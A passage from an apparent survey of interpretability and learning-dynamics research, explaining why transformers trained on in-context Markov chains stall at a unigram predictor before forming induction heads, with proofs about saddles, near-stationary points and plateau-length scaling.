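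The conference version has a better design, with three states. One group of models trains only on chains whose transition matrices are doubly stochastic, meaning that the columns as well as the rows sum to 1. All states are equally common in the long run, so token frequencies are useless. For the other group, 75% of the sequences come from the same kind of chain and 25% from chains with identical rows, where only token frequencies matter. Edelman and colleagues plot the test loss against the number of doubly stochastic sequences seen, so at each point on the graph the mixed group has seen as many of these as the first group, plus a third as many of the other kind. The mixed group still took longer to reach a low loss on the original distribution, although it did slightly better there once it had converged.

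This result is harder to explain away, because the transitions in the doubly stochastic chains are equally informative for both groups. But the extra sequences, a quarter of the training data, favour the unigram predictor over the bigram one. On a chain with identical rows, the best prediction pools all the tokens seen so far, while the bigram predictor uses only those that followed the current state, about a third of them. The ideal predictor for the mixture must therefore infer which kind of chain produced the sequence. The delay could come from this conflict and not from the model settling on a simple solution. Neither group trained on the original distribution, in which every chain carries both kinds of signal. So although the experiment supports the claim that extra unigram data slows the bigram solution down, it doesn't measure how much of the plateau in the original run comes from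 this effect. Edelman and colleagues write only that the bias "may" slow learning.

### Evidence against the distractor account

The small model described in the previous section, with one list of position weights v and one matching table W, can represent the unigram predictor exactly. In the first version of their paper, however, Edelman and colleagues report that it spends much less time at that solution than the transformer does, if any. This suggests that being able to represent the unigram solution is not enough to cause a long plateau. The conference version describes two stages of learning for the small model as well, but that model has a softmax in its first layer and starts training from different initial values. Whether a small model plateaus at the unigram solution may therefore depend on such details.

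In some other tasks, partial solutions help. Edelman and colleagues contrast their result with the work of Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz (2023), who study how long a neural network takes to learn different functions. One easy example is a sum such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where each x is randomly +1 or −1. Learning the first term makes the second easier to find, and learning the second makes the third easier. The last term alone takes much longer to learn, because no smaller part of it gives the network a useful signal. Whether a partial solution helps or hinders therefore depends on whether it includes something the full solution needs.

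The unigram solution may include such a part. The simplified model of Gibson, Cui and Reddy combines several routes from the input to the prediction, and on the unigram plateau one of them averages the earlier tokens through the first layer alone. The finished induction head doesn't use this route, but they calculate that it gives the strongest early push towards attending to the previous token. This is because random chains tend slightly to return to the state before the current one. With ten states, the chance that the next token equals the one before the current token is on average about 0.108, compared with 0.1 for a uniform guess, so giving the previous token a little extra weight improves the average slightly.

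To test this, they replaced the second-to-last token of every sequence with a new random draw, which removes this short-range correlation but keeps the longer-range statistics. In the original setting, attention to the previous token grew in proportion to training time. After the change, it grew with the square of training time, which is much slower at first. The matching weight in the second layer grew in proportion to training time in both settings.

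So a part of the network that produces the unigram prediction also helps start the bigram circuit. That complicates the distractor account but doesn't refute it, because the experiment removes a correlation from the data and leaves the unigram solution available. The results also come from a model trained with plain gradient descent to predict only the final token. Gibson, Cui and Reddy note that their theory leaves out effects of position signals and more sophisticated optimisers. Edelman and colleagues used one such optimiser, AdamW.

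### Other reasons for a long plateau

Some delay is likely even without a competing solution, because each layer's part of the circuit is of little use without the other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes an experiment on language models that fits this explanation. Olsson and colleagues built the previous-token step into the attention computation. One-layer models then acquired an in-context learning ability that they otherwise never develop, and in deeper models the sudden improvement came earlier. However, the experiment used ordinary text, so it can't show how much of the delay in the Markov task has the same cause.

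Sequence length also affects the time to the drop. In Gibson, Cui and Reddy's theory, when a model trains only on its prediction after N tokens, this time grows roughly as N/log N, and their simulations agree. Going from 128 to 256 tokens would then make the wait about 1.8 times as long. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) finds that, for a minimal in-context task and a modified transformer, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so the same change would make the wait four times as long. Both results can be right because the tasks and architectures differ. Length can't explain the differences between groups in the data experiments of Edelman and colleagues, because the groups being compared used the same task length.

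Another possibility is that a model first learns whatever reduces the loss most. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, tested this on a single fixed chain, which requires no in-context counting. The next token depends on the last 12 tokens, split into three groups of four that influence it to different degrees. A one-layer model with three heads learned the groups in order of influence. All three heads first attended to the strongest group, then one moved to the second strongest, and eventually each head attended to a different group. As in the runs on random chains, the KL divergence from each partial predictor fell, then rose as the model learned the next group.

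Yüksel and colleagues then varied how much the groups differed in influence, using a reduced version of the model. When each group had 1.3 or 1.5 times the influence of the next, the model learned in three stages, which were more clearly separated at 1.5. When all three groups had the same influence, it learned in two stages, first one group and then the other two together. If the heads started out identical, the model only ever learned one group, because nothing made the heads differ.

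The same principle fits the order of learning in the Markov task with two states, but not with ten. With two states, moving from a uniform guess to the true token shares lowers the loss by 0.13, from 0.69 to 0.56, and knowing the transitions lowers it by only another 0.08. With ten states, knowing the shares lowers the loss by only about 0.04, because the long-run distribution of a large random chain is nearly uniform, while knowing the transitions lowers it by about eight times as much. The models of Gibson, Cui and Reddy still reach the unigram predictor first, so the size of the loss reduction can't be the whole explanation. A model also has to learn very little to reach the unigram solution, whatever the number of states, because an untrained attention layer already averages the earlier tokens roughly evenly.

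The weights keep changing during the plateau, even though the loss hardly does. Shortly before the second drop, Edelman and colleagues saw the first layer begin to favour positions an odd number of places back, although only the position one place back is useful. In the simplified model of Gibson, Cui and Reddy, the two weights that matter grow steadily from the start, but the loss drops sharply only when they become large enough for the softmax to concentrate the attention. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion measured the gradient's size throughout their trigram runs and found that it stays small on each plateau and spikes at each drop.

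## Proofs about the loss surface: why training stalls at lower-order statistics

On each plateau in these training runs, the model's predictions match a simpler predictor and the gradient is small. Several proofs explain this by the shape of the loss surface, which is the loss as a function of the model's weights. For a model that learns one fixed chain, the surface can have points that gradient descent cannot leave. For the in-context task, the proofs show only that the surface becomes almost flat at each lower-order predictor.

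### Stationary points, saddles and local minima

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. At a stationary point every slope is zero, so training stops if it lands exactly there. A stationary point is a local minimum if no small change to the weights lowers the loss, and a local minimum is bad if the loss is lower somewhere else. A stationary point is a saddle if some small changes lower the loss and others raise it.

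An example with two weights shows the difference. Suppose a network's output depends on the product uv, and training tries to bring that product to a target m. The loss is

$$\tfrac12\,(m-uv)^2,$$

and its slopes are −v(m − uv) for u and −u(m − uv) for v. Both are zero at u = v = 0. Changing only one weight from there does nothing, because the product stays zero. With m = 1, raising both weights together lowers the loss and moving them in opposite directions raises it, so the point is a saddle. If training starts nearby, at u = v = ε, the weights grow exponentially, but they need a time of about ln(1/ε) before the loss falls much. That is 4.6 for ε = 0.01 and 9.2 for ε = 0.0001. The loss curve shows a plateau and then a drop.

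If the network uses one weight in both places, so that v always equals u, then with m = −1 the loss becomes ½(1 + u²)². Since u² cannot be negative, the loss is lowest at u = 0, so the point that was a saddle with separate weights is now a minimum.

Gradient descent with small steps can't leave a local minimum, but a saddle normally only delays it. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) cites a proof that plain gradient descent eventually escapes strict saddles, where the surface curves downward in at least one direction, but can take exponential time to do so. Random noise in the updates helps, but *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that most of the training time can still be spent near a saddle.

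### One chain, stored in the weights

*Attention with Markov* (Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) studies a one-layer transformer with one attention head and a feedforward layer. Every training sequence comes from the same two-state chain, which moves from 0 to 1 with probability p and from 1 to 0 with probability q. The model can store p and q in its weights, so this is not in-context learning.

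The model outputs the log odds of a 1, which is the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of a 0. The correct log odds are ln((1−q)/q) after a 1 and ln(p/(1−p)) after a 0. They differ by

$$m=\ln\frac{(1-p)(1-q)}{pq}.$$

When p + q is below 1, m is positive and a 1 is more likely after a 1 than after a 0. When p + q is above 1, m is negative and a 1 is more likely after a 0.

If the attention and feedforward layers add nothing, the model computes this difference as the dot product of the embedding, which represents the input token, and the output vector, which converts the final result into log odds. Many language models use the same weights for both, which is called weight tying. The product is then the squared length of one vector, which cannot be negative, just as in the example with u = v.

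Makkuva and colleagues prove that with tied weights and p + q above 1, the full one-layer model has a bad local minimum where the shared vector is zero. There, the model ignores its input and always predicts 1 with its long-run probability, p/(p+q). A perfect solution also exists, because the feedforward layer can supply the negative difference. The loss at the local minimum exceeds the optimal loss by the mutual information between neighbouring tokens, which measures how much the current token reveals about the next. Without weight tying, the same point is a saddle.

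The experiments agree with the theorems. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, m is −1.39. The tied model predicted a 1 with probability 0.38 at every position, matching the stationary distribution, and its loss settled at 0.67, although 0.62 was possible. The untied model learned the correct probabilities. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.3, m is 2.23, and both models learned them.

The theorems cover one-layer models and chains of order 1. In models with two or more layers, Makkuva and colleagues saw the loss pause at the value it takes when the model predicts the stationary distribution, then fall to the optimum, with or without weight tying. They leave open why this happens. They also tried chains in which the next token depends only on the token before the current one. The models predicted the stationary distribution even with p = 0.2 and q = 0.3, and neither more layers nor an extensive search over training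 settings helped. Limiting how far back the model could attend did help, and a one-layer model learned the chain with a window of up to about 50 tokens, but not with 100.

The bad minimum cannot be the unigram plateau of the in-context runs. A model stuck in the bad minimum outputs a constant prediction stored in its weights, whereas the unigram predictor counts the tokens in the sequence. If every sequence comes from a new chain, the best constant prediction is uniform. A model stuck in a bad local minimum would also never leave it, but all ten of Edelman and colleagues' runs left the unigram plateau.

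### Starting weights decide whether training gets stuck

The existence of a bad minimum does not mean that training ends up there. Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Local to Global*, work out when it does, using a reduced version of the tied model with only two weights. The weight e sets the size of the embedding and w sets the strength of the feedforward layer. The reduced model leaves out attention, which contributed only about 1% of the attention layer's output in a trained model. It predicts perfectly when

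$$e^2\,(1+2w|w|)=m.$$

The factor in brackets is positive when w is above −1/√2, or about −0.71, and negative below that. All the other stationary points lie on the line e = 0, where the model predicts the stationary distribution. There is a saddle at w = −0.71, and the type of every other point on the line depends on the chain:

| Chain | e = 0, w above −0.71 | e = 0, w below −0.71 |
|---|---|---|
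| p + q above 1 | bad local minima | local maxima |
| p + q below 1 | local maxima | bad local minima |

Bad minima therefore exist for both kinds of chain. The earlier experiments got stuck only when p + q was above 1 because training normally starts from small random weights, close to e = 0 and w = 0. This starting point is near the bad minima when p + q is above 1, but near the local maxima, which training leaves, when p + q is below 1.

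When p + q is above 1, a model that starts with a positive w stays stuck. The slope for w is proportional to |w|, so it shrinks to zero as w approaches zero, and w never becomes negative. The factor in brackets therefore stays positive, and because m is negative, training can only shrink e towards zero. This argument holds for gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

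The same analysis identifies starting weights that work for either kind of chain. With w = −1, for example, any e with absolute value above about 0.39 leads to the optimum. Makkuva and colleagues tested this on the full one-layer transformer with p = 0.5 and q = 0.8. Small random starting weights led to the unigram loss, and larger weights chosen according to the theory led to the optimal bigram loss. When they add an attention weight to the reduced model, they can still prove that training converges to a stationary point, but they no longer have a formula for which starting weights lead to which point.

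### When prediction errors cancel

For the in-context task, where each sequence has its own chain, *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* starts from a formula for the gradient. Let x be the sequence so far, p(s | x) the true probability that token s comes next, and p_θ(s | x) the model's probability. The slope of the expected loss for a weight θ_i is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_s\big(p_\theta(s\mid x)-p(s\mid x)\big)\,\frac{\partial\log p_\theta(s\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right],$$

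where the average runs over chains and sequences. The first factor is the prediction error. The second is the score function, which measures how the model's log probabilities respond to a small change in the weight. The formula follows from differentiating the loss and then adding a term that equals zero because the model's probabilities always sum to 1.

A model can therefore make errors on every prediction and still have a gradient of zero, if the errors cancel once the formula weights them by the score. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion prove that a setting of the weights is a stationary point if the score function there depends only on the chain and the last few tokens, and the model outputs the correct next-token probabilities for someone who knows the chain but sees only those tokens.

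The unigram predictor on bigram data is the simplest case. The two-state chain from the first section stays in state 1 with probability 0.9 and moves from state 2 to state 1 with probability 0.5, so it spends 5/6 of its time in state 1. After a long sequence, the unigram predictor gives token 1 a probability of about 5/6, whichever state the chain is in.

| Current token | Share of the time | Prediction | Truth | Error |
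|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/6 | 0.833 | 0.9 | −0.067 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 0.833 | 0.5 | +0.333 |

The average error is 5/6 × (−0.067) + 1/6 × 0.333 = 0, so a weight that shifts the log odds of token 1 by the same amount whatever the current token is has a slope of zero. A weight that shifted them only after a 1 would have a slope of 5/6 × (−0.067) = −0.056, so gradient descent would increase it. The unigram predictor is therefore a stationary point only if no single weight can make the prediction depend on the current token.

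### Lower-order predictors inside a transformer

To show that this can happen in a transformer, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion give explicit weights that implement each lower-order predictor. They use the simplified two-layer network from their trigram runs, which has no feedforward layers. Each first-layer head writes to its own block of the vector. The second layer has a single head, which outputs the next-token probabilities directly.

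For an n-gram predictor, the network needs n − 1 heads in the first layer. Head h copies the token h places back. The second layer then compares the tokens before each earlier position with the most recent tokens in the sequence. For a k-gram predictor with k smaller than n, the construction switches off every first-layer head that looks back k or more places by setting its value matrix to zero, and it removes the corresponding blocks from the second layer's comparison. When the network predicts token T + 1, the attention score of position j is

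$$\text{score}_j=c\sum_{l=1}^{k-1}\,[x_{j-l}=x_{T+1-l}],$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the two tokens match and c sets the scale of the weights. A position where all k − 1 tokens match gets at least e^c times the attention of any position with a mismatch. As c grows, the head averages over the full matches only, which is exactly what the k-gram predictor does.

At the bigram point, the remaining errors of a network learning trigram data depend on the token two places back. The network can use that token only if a first-layer head copies it and the second layer compares it. While either part is zero, a small change to the other has no effect on the prediction, as with u and v in the two-weight example. Positions that do not match on the last token also contribute almost nothing to the gradient, because a softmax weight close to zero barely responds to small changes. The rest of the score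 function depends only on the chain and the last token, so the errors cancel.

For the unigram point, the cancellation is exact at every sequence length. With k = 1 the sum in the score is empty, and the construction sets the second layer's query and key matrices to zero. The slope for each matrix contains the other as a factor, so both slopes are zero. From the bigram point upwards, the cancellation is only approximate. The theorem states that the size of the gradient at the k-gram point θ_k is

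$$\|\nabla L(\theta_k)\|=\sqrt{c}\;\mathbb{E}\,O\!\left(\|p_k-\hat p_k\|^2\right)+O\!\left(T\sqrt{c}\,e^{-c}\right).$$

Here p_k is the true distribution of the next token given the last k − 1 tokens, and p̂_k is the estimate from counts in a sequence of length T. The first term comes from the estimate's random error, and the second from the attention on positions without a full match. Both go to zero as the sequence length and the weights grow. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion therefore call these points near-stationary.

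They state that the first term shrinks exponentially with the sequence length T. But the average squared error of a frequency normally shrinks only in proportion to 1/T (for fair coin tosses it is 0.25/T), so the bound falls more slowly than exponentially. The gradient still vanishes if c grows slowly enough, for example as 2 ln T.

In their trigram runs, both first-layer heads attended to the previous token on the bigram plateau, whereas in the main construction only one of the two heads is active. But in an appendix, they add a version in which all heads copy the previous token and use symmetry to show that the gradient vanishes there too.

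### What near-stationarity leaves open

A point where the gradient vanishes in a limit is not necessarily a local minimum, or even a stationary point at any finite setting of the weights. Makkuva and colleagues examine the curvature at their bad minimum and show that no nearby point has lower loss. The theorem of Varre, Yüce and Flammarion covers only the gradient, so at finite sequence length and weight size, the surface around a bigram point could be a saddle, a shallow minimum or a gentle slope. Varre and colleagues write that training escapes through the curvature of the surface or through random noise, but they do not prove it.

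The theorem also doesn't determine how long a plateau lasts. Near a saddle, that depends on how close training comes to the saddle and how steeply the surface curves away from it, and the theorem gives neither. Because its bound has unspecified constants, it can't be used to calculate how flat the surface is for the 32-token sequences in the experiments. If the loss averages over all positions, as in Edelman and colleagues' runs, the result applies mainly to the later positions, since a prediction made after five tokens rests on very poor estimates.

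The theorem also does not show which way training will leave a near-stationary point, or which of these points it will visit. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion extend their argument, for inputs of one fixed length, to show that predictors that use only the token two places back are also near-stationary. Yet the five runs described earlier all learned to use the previous token first. They also sketch an extension to transformers with feedforward layers, but their own trigram model with such layers went straight from the unigram plateau to the final solution, so training can evidently bypass a near-stationary point.

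Training that passes from one such point to the next, with a more complex solution each time, is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) reports proofs of it for linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks trained on particular data. Proving it for a whole training run remains an open problem, especially in deeper networks. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers have not fully established the link between this theory and the specialisation of attention heads in realistic transformers.

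The unigram plateau need not be a saddle. Gibson, Cui and Reddy computed the loss surface of their simplified model for two weights, the first layer's preference for the previous position and the second layer's matching strength, with the output weights optimized at each point. The surface is nearly flat around zero, has a cliff where both weights are about 1, and is flat again beyond it. The slope at zero is small but not zero. Slightly increasing the preference for the previous position makes the prediction, and therefore the score function, depend on the token there. Random chains have a slight tendency to return to that token, so the errors don't cancel.

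## Proofs about gradient descent: how a model leaves the unigram plateau

The loss surface is nearly flat at the unigram predictor, yet training consistently leaves this region and ends at the induction head. To explain this, several groups have calculated how the weights move under gradient descent. Their models are much simpler than a transformer, and some proofs also fix the order in which the weights train.

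### Two steps in the minimal model

Edelman and colleagues do the calculation for their minimal model, which has a list v in place of the first attention layer and a table W_k in place of the second. Let v_d be the weight on the token d places back, so that v_0 belongs to the token itself. After p tokens, the model gives token i the score

$$f_i=\sum_{t=1}^{p}[x_t=i]\sum_{d=0}^{t-1}v_d\,W_k(x_p,x_{t-d}).$$

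Each occurrence of i contributes to i's score according to how well the tokens at and before it match the current token x_p. For the bigram predictor, v must be zero except at v_1, and W_k must be zero off its diagonal.

Every entry of v and W_k starts at the same small number c. An occurrence of a token at position t then adds c²t to that token's score, because there are t tokens at or before it. On the ten-token sequence from the first section, the scores are 28c² for token 1, 20c² for token 2 and 7c² for token 3. So the untrained model already counts tokens, though it gives later occurrences more weight.

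The proof covers chains with two states and replaces the usual loss with a margin loss, which penalises every wrong token that does not score at least Δ below the true next token. Edelman and colleagues choose Δ large enough to penalise every wrong token. The loss is then linear in the scores, and a gradient step raises the score of the true next token relative to the average. This lets them work out the expected gradient by hand.

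After one step with learning rate η on sequences of length N, the first layer's weights are

$$v_d=c+\frac{c\eta}{N}\left[\frac{(N-d)(N-d+1)}{2}\,D+O(N)\right],\qquad D=\tfrac32-\ln 4\approx 0.114.$$

The constant D measures how useful token frequencies are. Averaged over chains, two tokens far apart in the same sequence agree 61.4% of the time, 11.4 points more than fair coin tosses. The fraction counts the pairs of positions that have a token d places back. With 100 tokens, the count is 5,050 for the current position and 4,950 for one place back, so v_0 grows the most, but only about 2% more than v_1. The gradient contains no information about which distance is useful, because a uniform W_k treats every token as a match.

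In the second layer, by contrast, every entry of W_k grows in proportion to N², but the diagonal entries grow about four times as much as the others (the coefficients are 0.045 and 0.011), so matching tokens begin to count for more than non-matching ones.

Token frequencies cause this too. To leading order, the entry for current token m and earlier token l grows in proportion to the average over chains of

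$$\pi_m\,\pi_l\,(\pi_1-\pi_2)\left(P_{m1}-\tfrac12\right),$$

where π₁ and π₂ are the chain's long-run token shares and P_{m1} is its probability of moving from m to 1. When m and l are both 1, chains with many 1s dominate the average. Such chains tend to stay in state 1, so a token count correctly favours another 1. When m is 1 and l is 2, the product π₁π₂ is largest in chains where both tokens are equally common, and there a count favours neither. So although token frequencies may delay the bigram solution, they also give the second layer its first push towards it.

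The second layer can also start learning when token frequencies are useless. Edelman and colleagues show this by repeating the calculation for chains whose rows are mirror images. The second layer's diagonal entries still grow, but in proportion to N rather than N², and the other entries do not change. All the entries of v shrink slightly, and v_0 shrinks the most, so the first layer no longer favours the current position. The researchers take this as support for their experimental finding that transformers learned faster on data without a unigram signal.

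### Why odd distances grow

Once W_k has larger entries on its diagonal, the gradient for v does depend on distance. In the second step, each v_d receives a push from these larger entries. Evaluating the formula of Edelman and colleagues for long sequences gives a coefficient for each distance:

| Places back | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the push | 0.102 | 0.125 | 0.089 | 0.105 | 0.089 |

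The push is largest for one place back, so with long enough sequences v_1 becomes the largest entry after the second step. (In the paper, one term of the formula behind 0.125 has the wrong sign, which would make the total negative. An earlier integral in the same proof gives the correct value.)

The coefficients also alternate with distance. They are larger at distances of one and three than at two and four, although only a distance of one is useful to the finished circuit. This happens because some chains tend to stay in their state and others tend to switch. Suppose a chain with states 1 and 2 usually switches. One step after a 1 it is probably in state 2, after two steps it is probably back in state 1, and after three steps it is probably in state 2 again. The state three steps after a 1 therefore helps predict the state one step after, while the state two steps after is misleading. In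 a chain that usually stays, the state is probably still 1 at all three distances. So odd distances help in both kinds of chain, while at even distances the effects of the two kinds nearly cancel. For very distant tokens the coefficient settles at 0.091, which reflects token frequencies alone.

This comes from λ = a + b − 1, where a and b are the probabilities of staying in states 1 and 2. After d steps, the effect of the starting state is multiplied by λ^d. If the chain tends to switch states, λ is negative, so the sign of λ^d alternates with d.

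The same alternating pattern appeared in the transformer runs shortly before the second drop in the loss. Edelman and colleagues estimated how much attention the first layer gives each distance by applying the softmax to the positional part of the score, which is a fair approximation when position dominates the score. With two states, odd distances stood out after about 64,000 training sequences, and only for the first few places back. The calculation implies this useless side effect and a real network also shows it, which is good evidence that the minimal model captures something of how transformers learn this task. It doesn't show that the two share the rest of their training dynamics.

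The calculation also suggests why a model might pass through the unigram predictor. If the first update to W_k is small, because of the learning rate or the initial size of v, W_k stays almost uniform. The model then counts tokens whatever v is, since v affects only how much weight each position gets. Edelman and colleagues believe something similar holds back the transformer, but they don't prove it.

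### Reaching the bigram predictor in two steps

Edelman and colleagues also prove that two steps can be enough to reach the bigram solution, if the training data change between them.

1. Take one gradient step on the original distribution, with a learning rate of order 1/N². This gives W_k its diagonal and leaves v almost unchanged.
2. Take one step on chains whose two staying probabilities are equal and lie within ε of one half, with a learning rate of order 1/N and a weight decay of 1.

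A weight decay of 1 erases the old weights, so the final weights consist only of the second gradient. The diagonal from the first step still matters because that gradient depends on it. For long sequences, the resulting model outputs the bigram counts times a constant, plus an error smaller by a factor of order ε².

Training on a planned sequence of data like this is called curriculum learning. The chains in the second step are close to fair coin tosses. Their token frequencies carry no information, so the only signal is a faint one in the transitions. Edelman and colleagues call these chains the "hard" examples of the task.

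The paper is inconsistent about the learning rates. Its main text states that the first step needs the larger rate and offers this as a possible reason why the second phase takes so long. The formal statement and proof instead use a rate about N times larger in the second step. The formal version also fits the plateau better. With a single learning rate, as in normal training, the part that needs the larger rate learns more slowly, and in this model that part is the first layer.

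The proof shows that gradient descent can learn both parts of the circuit, and that in this model the first layer can't learn its part until the second layer has started learning its own. But the proof covers two large steps on expected gradients, while the original transformers take almost 2,000 small steps with AdamW and the ordinary loss. It also can't explain why the loss drops so suddenly, because the minimal model has no softmax.

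### Eight parameters and an unlimited supply of chains

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* has a theory that keeps the softmax and the ordinary loss. Gibson, Cui and Reddy start from a two-layer transformer trained on a new random chain for every sequence, and remove whatever the induction head does not need. Each layer writes its output to a separate part of the vector, learned position weights replace the usual position encoding, and the feedforward layers are gone. The model predicts only the token after position N. Its prediction is a weighted average of four distributions:

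- the current token, with weight w_A;
- the first layer's average of the tokens so far, with weight w_B;
- the second layer's average of the tokens, with weight w_C, which becomes the induction head;
- the second layer's average of the first layer's averages, with weight w_D.

The next simplification uses symmetry. All states are alike on average, so in any table that compares tokens, the diagonal entries should all share one value and the off-diagonal entries another. Only the difference between the two values matters, because adding a constant to every input of a softmax doesn't change its output. This leaves one number for the first layer's matching and four for the second layer's, since the query and the key can each use either the token or the stored average. With the three free weights in the mixture (the four must sum to 1), the model has eight parameters besides the position weights.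 As a check, Gibson, Cui and Reddy also trained a version without the symmetry built in, and the diagonal entries of its matching table grew by equal amounts.

Training starts with all position and matching weights at zero and each mixture weight at a quarter, so both layers average all earlier tokens evenly. Three of the four routes therefore give the same unigram prediction. The route through w_A predicts that the current token will repeat, which is usually wrong, and gradient descent quickly reduces its weight to zero. The other three routes then have a weight of one third each, and the model is on the unigram plateau.

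After that, only two numbers change appreciably, apart from the mixture weights. The first, δ, controls how strongly the first layer attends to the previous token, which receives a share e^δ/(i − 1 + e^δ) of the attention at position i. The second, β, is the second layer's matching strength. The second layer's score for an earlier position is β times the share of the first layer's attention at that position that falls on copies of the current token. When δ and β are both very large, the model computes the raw bigram frequencies.

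### Two small biases

A rough calculation, in which every count equals its long-run average, gives a loss near the plateau that depends only on the product βδ. The plateau is then a saddle, as in the example with two weights u and v in the previous section. Training could leave the plateau with β and δ both positive or both negative, but only the positive direction leads to an induction head. The calculation can't explain why training always takes the positive direction.

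Gibson, Cui and Reddy therefore keep the small corrections that the averages leave out. With H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which is about ln N + 0.58, the loss near the plateau is approximately

$$L\approx L_{\text{unigram}}-\frac{w_C\,I\,H_N}{N}\,\beta\,(1+\delta)-\frac{w_B\,F_1}{N}\,\delta.$$

The constants I and F₁ are both positive, so the loss falls when either weight increases from zero.

The bias in δ comes from the tendency of random chains to return to the state before the current one. For C states and a Dirichlet parameter of α, its size is

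$$F_1=\frac{C-1}{C^2\alpha+C},$$

or about 0.08 for ten states and a flat prior. The tendency exists because a chain can stay in the same state twice in a row. Leaving a state and coming back takes two transitions from different rows of the matrix, which are independent, so the average probability of each such return is exactly 1/C². Staying twice uses the same random probability both times, and the average of a square is larger than the square of the average. With ten states, staying twice in a given state has an average probability of 2/110, or 0.018, and not 0.01. Attending slightly more to the previous token therefore improves the first layer's average as a prediction.

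The bias in β comes from the early tokens. Suppose the current token is a 1. While δ is zero, the first layer stores at every position the average of all tokens so far, and the second layer's score for that position is β times the share of 1s. Directly after an earlier 1, that share is higher by roughly 1/i at position i, because one of the i tokens must be a 1. So a small positive β shifts attention towards the tokens that came after earlier 1s, even though the first layer has not yet learned to single out the previous token. Adding up 1/i over the sequence gives H_N, which is 7.5 for 1,024 tokens, and the first two dozen positions contribute half of that.

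Gibson, Cui and Reddy prove that I cannot be negative for any transition matrix. If all ten states were equally common, I would be about 0.08, the same as F₁. By that rough estimate, β grows about seven times as fast as δ when the sequence has 1,024 tokens. With w_B and w_C at one third, the equations for the two weights are

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx\frac{I\,H_N}{3N},\qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt}\approx\frac{F_1+I\,H_N\,\beta}{3N},$$

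where t is training time.

These equations explain the resampling experiment from the section on training runs. Replacing the second-to-last token sets F₁ to zero but does not change I or H_N, so δ can grow only through β. Since β grows in proportion to t, δ grows in proportion to t². With the original data, F₁ dominates at first, so δ grows linearly.

The minimal model of Edelman and colleagues has no equivalent of the w_B route, which gives δ its main early push. In that model, the first layer affects the prediction only through the second layer's matching, so the first layer's initial gradient contains no information about the useful distance.

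### Why the drop is sudden

The softmax turns the steady growth of the two weights into a sudden change. At position 100, the previous token's share of the first layer's attention starts at 1% and rises to 2.7% when δ is 1, 17% when δ is 3 and 60% when δ is 5. The second layer's scores depend on β times this share and then pass through another softmax. Each layer's progress therefore makes the other's gradient larger, and both speed up.

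This produces the cliff in the loss surface from the previous section, where both weights are around 1. Beyond the cliff the surface is flat again, because attention already falls almost entirely on the right tokens and can hardly improve. During the drop, w_C comes to dominate the mixture and the other routes contribute less.

β grows at a rate proportional to H_N/N until it reaches the cliff, so the length of the plateau is proportional to N/log N. Increasing N from 256 to 1,024 tokens would make the plateau about 3.2 times as long. If the model is trained on its predictions at every position, as language models are, the average gradient on β is larger because early positions have a stronger bias. The plateau's length is then proportional to N/(log N)², and the same increase in N would make it about 2.6 times as long.

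### Where the scaling law fails

The law for a fixed prediction position held in the simplified model and in a two-layer transformer without its first feedforward layer. Gibson, Cui and Reddy then tested a less restricted network, with learned embeddings, ordinary query, key and value matrices and a feedforward layer at the end. They trained it with three random seeds per setting:

| Position signal and optimiser | Time to the drop as sequences get longer |
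|---|---|
| Relative position weights, plain gradient descent | follows the predicted law, for one or all positions |
| Relative position weights, AdamW | roughly constant when training on all positions; grows when training on one |
| Rotary encoding, AdamW | does not follow the law |

AdamW explains the second row because it divides each step by the size of recent gradients, which cancels the effect of sequence length if length only makes the gradients smaller. Gibson, Cui and Reddy attribute the dependence on length that remains with a single prediction position to noise from small batches of 64 sequences.

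Rotary encoding, which rotates the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position, mixes the position signal with the token information. No single weight corresponds to δ, and the theory does not cover the resulting dynamics.

The same paper documents the training stages of a full transformer that uses both AdamW and rotary encoding. The theory therefore explains the plateau in a related model, and its law for the plateau's length does not apply to the full transformer. Edelman and colleagues also used AdamW and trained on all positions in their original runs, though with relative position vectors. If their models behaved as in the second row of the table, longer sequences would not have lengthened their plateau much.

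The growth of β and δ also depends on the starting weights. In the simplified model β is a single number, but in an ordinary transformer it is a product of several matrices, including the embeddings and the second layer's queries and keys. When Gibson, Cui and Reddy started the attention matrices at a large scale, β still grew linearly with time but much faster, and δ gained a quadratic term even with the original data. When they started at a small scale, neither weight followed the simple growth laws. One would expect this of a product, because each factor's gradient is small while the other factors are small.

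### Other proofs for related tasks

Alberto Bietti and colleagues argue that, on their trigger-token task from the first section, a few gradient steps on a modified transformer with fixed random embeddings produce an approximate induction head. Nichani, Damian and Lee describe this argument as heuristic in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024). The argument also requires the vocabulary to be much larger than the sequence length, so a token rarely has many earlier occurrences to average over.

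The theorem of Nichani and colleagues applies to the opposite case, long sequences over few states, and to a broader family of tasks. A hidden graph determines which earlier position each token depends on. The graph is the same for every sequence, but the transition matrix is new each time. If every token depends on the one before it, the sequence is a Markov chain. The graph could instead link every even position to the odd position before it, like a list of questions and answers. The last token is drawn uniformly at random, independently of the earlier tokens, and the model has to predict what follows it.

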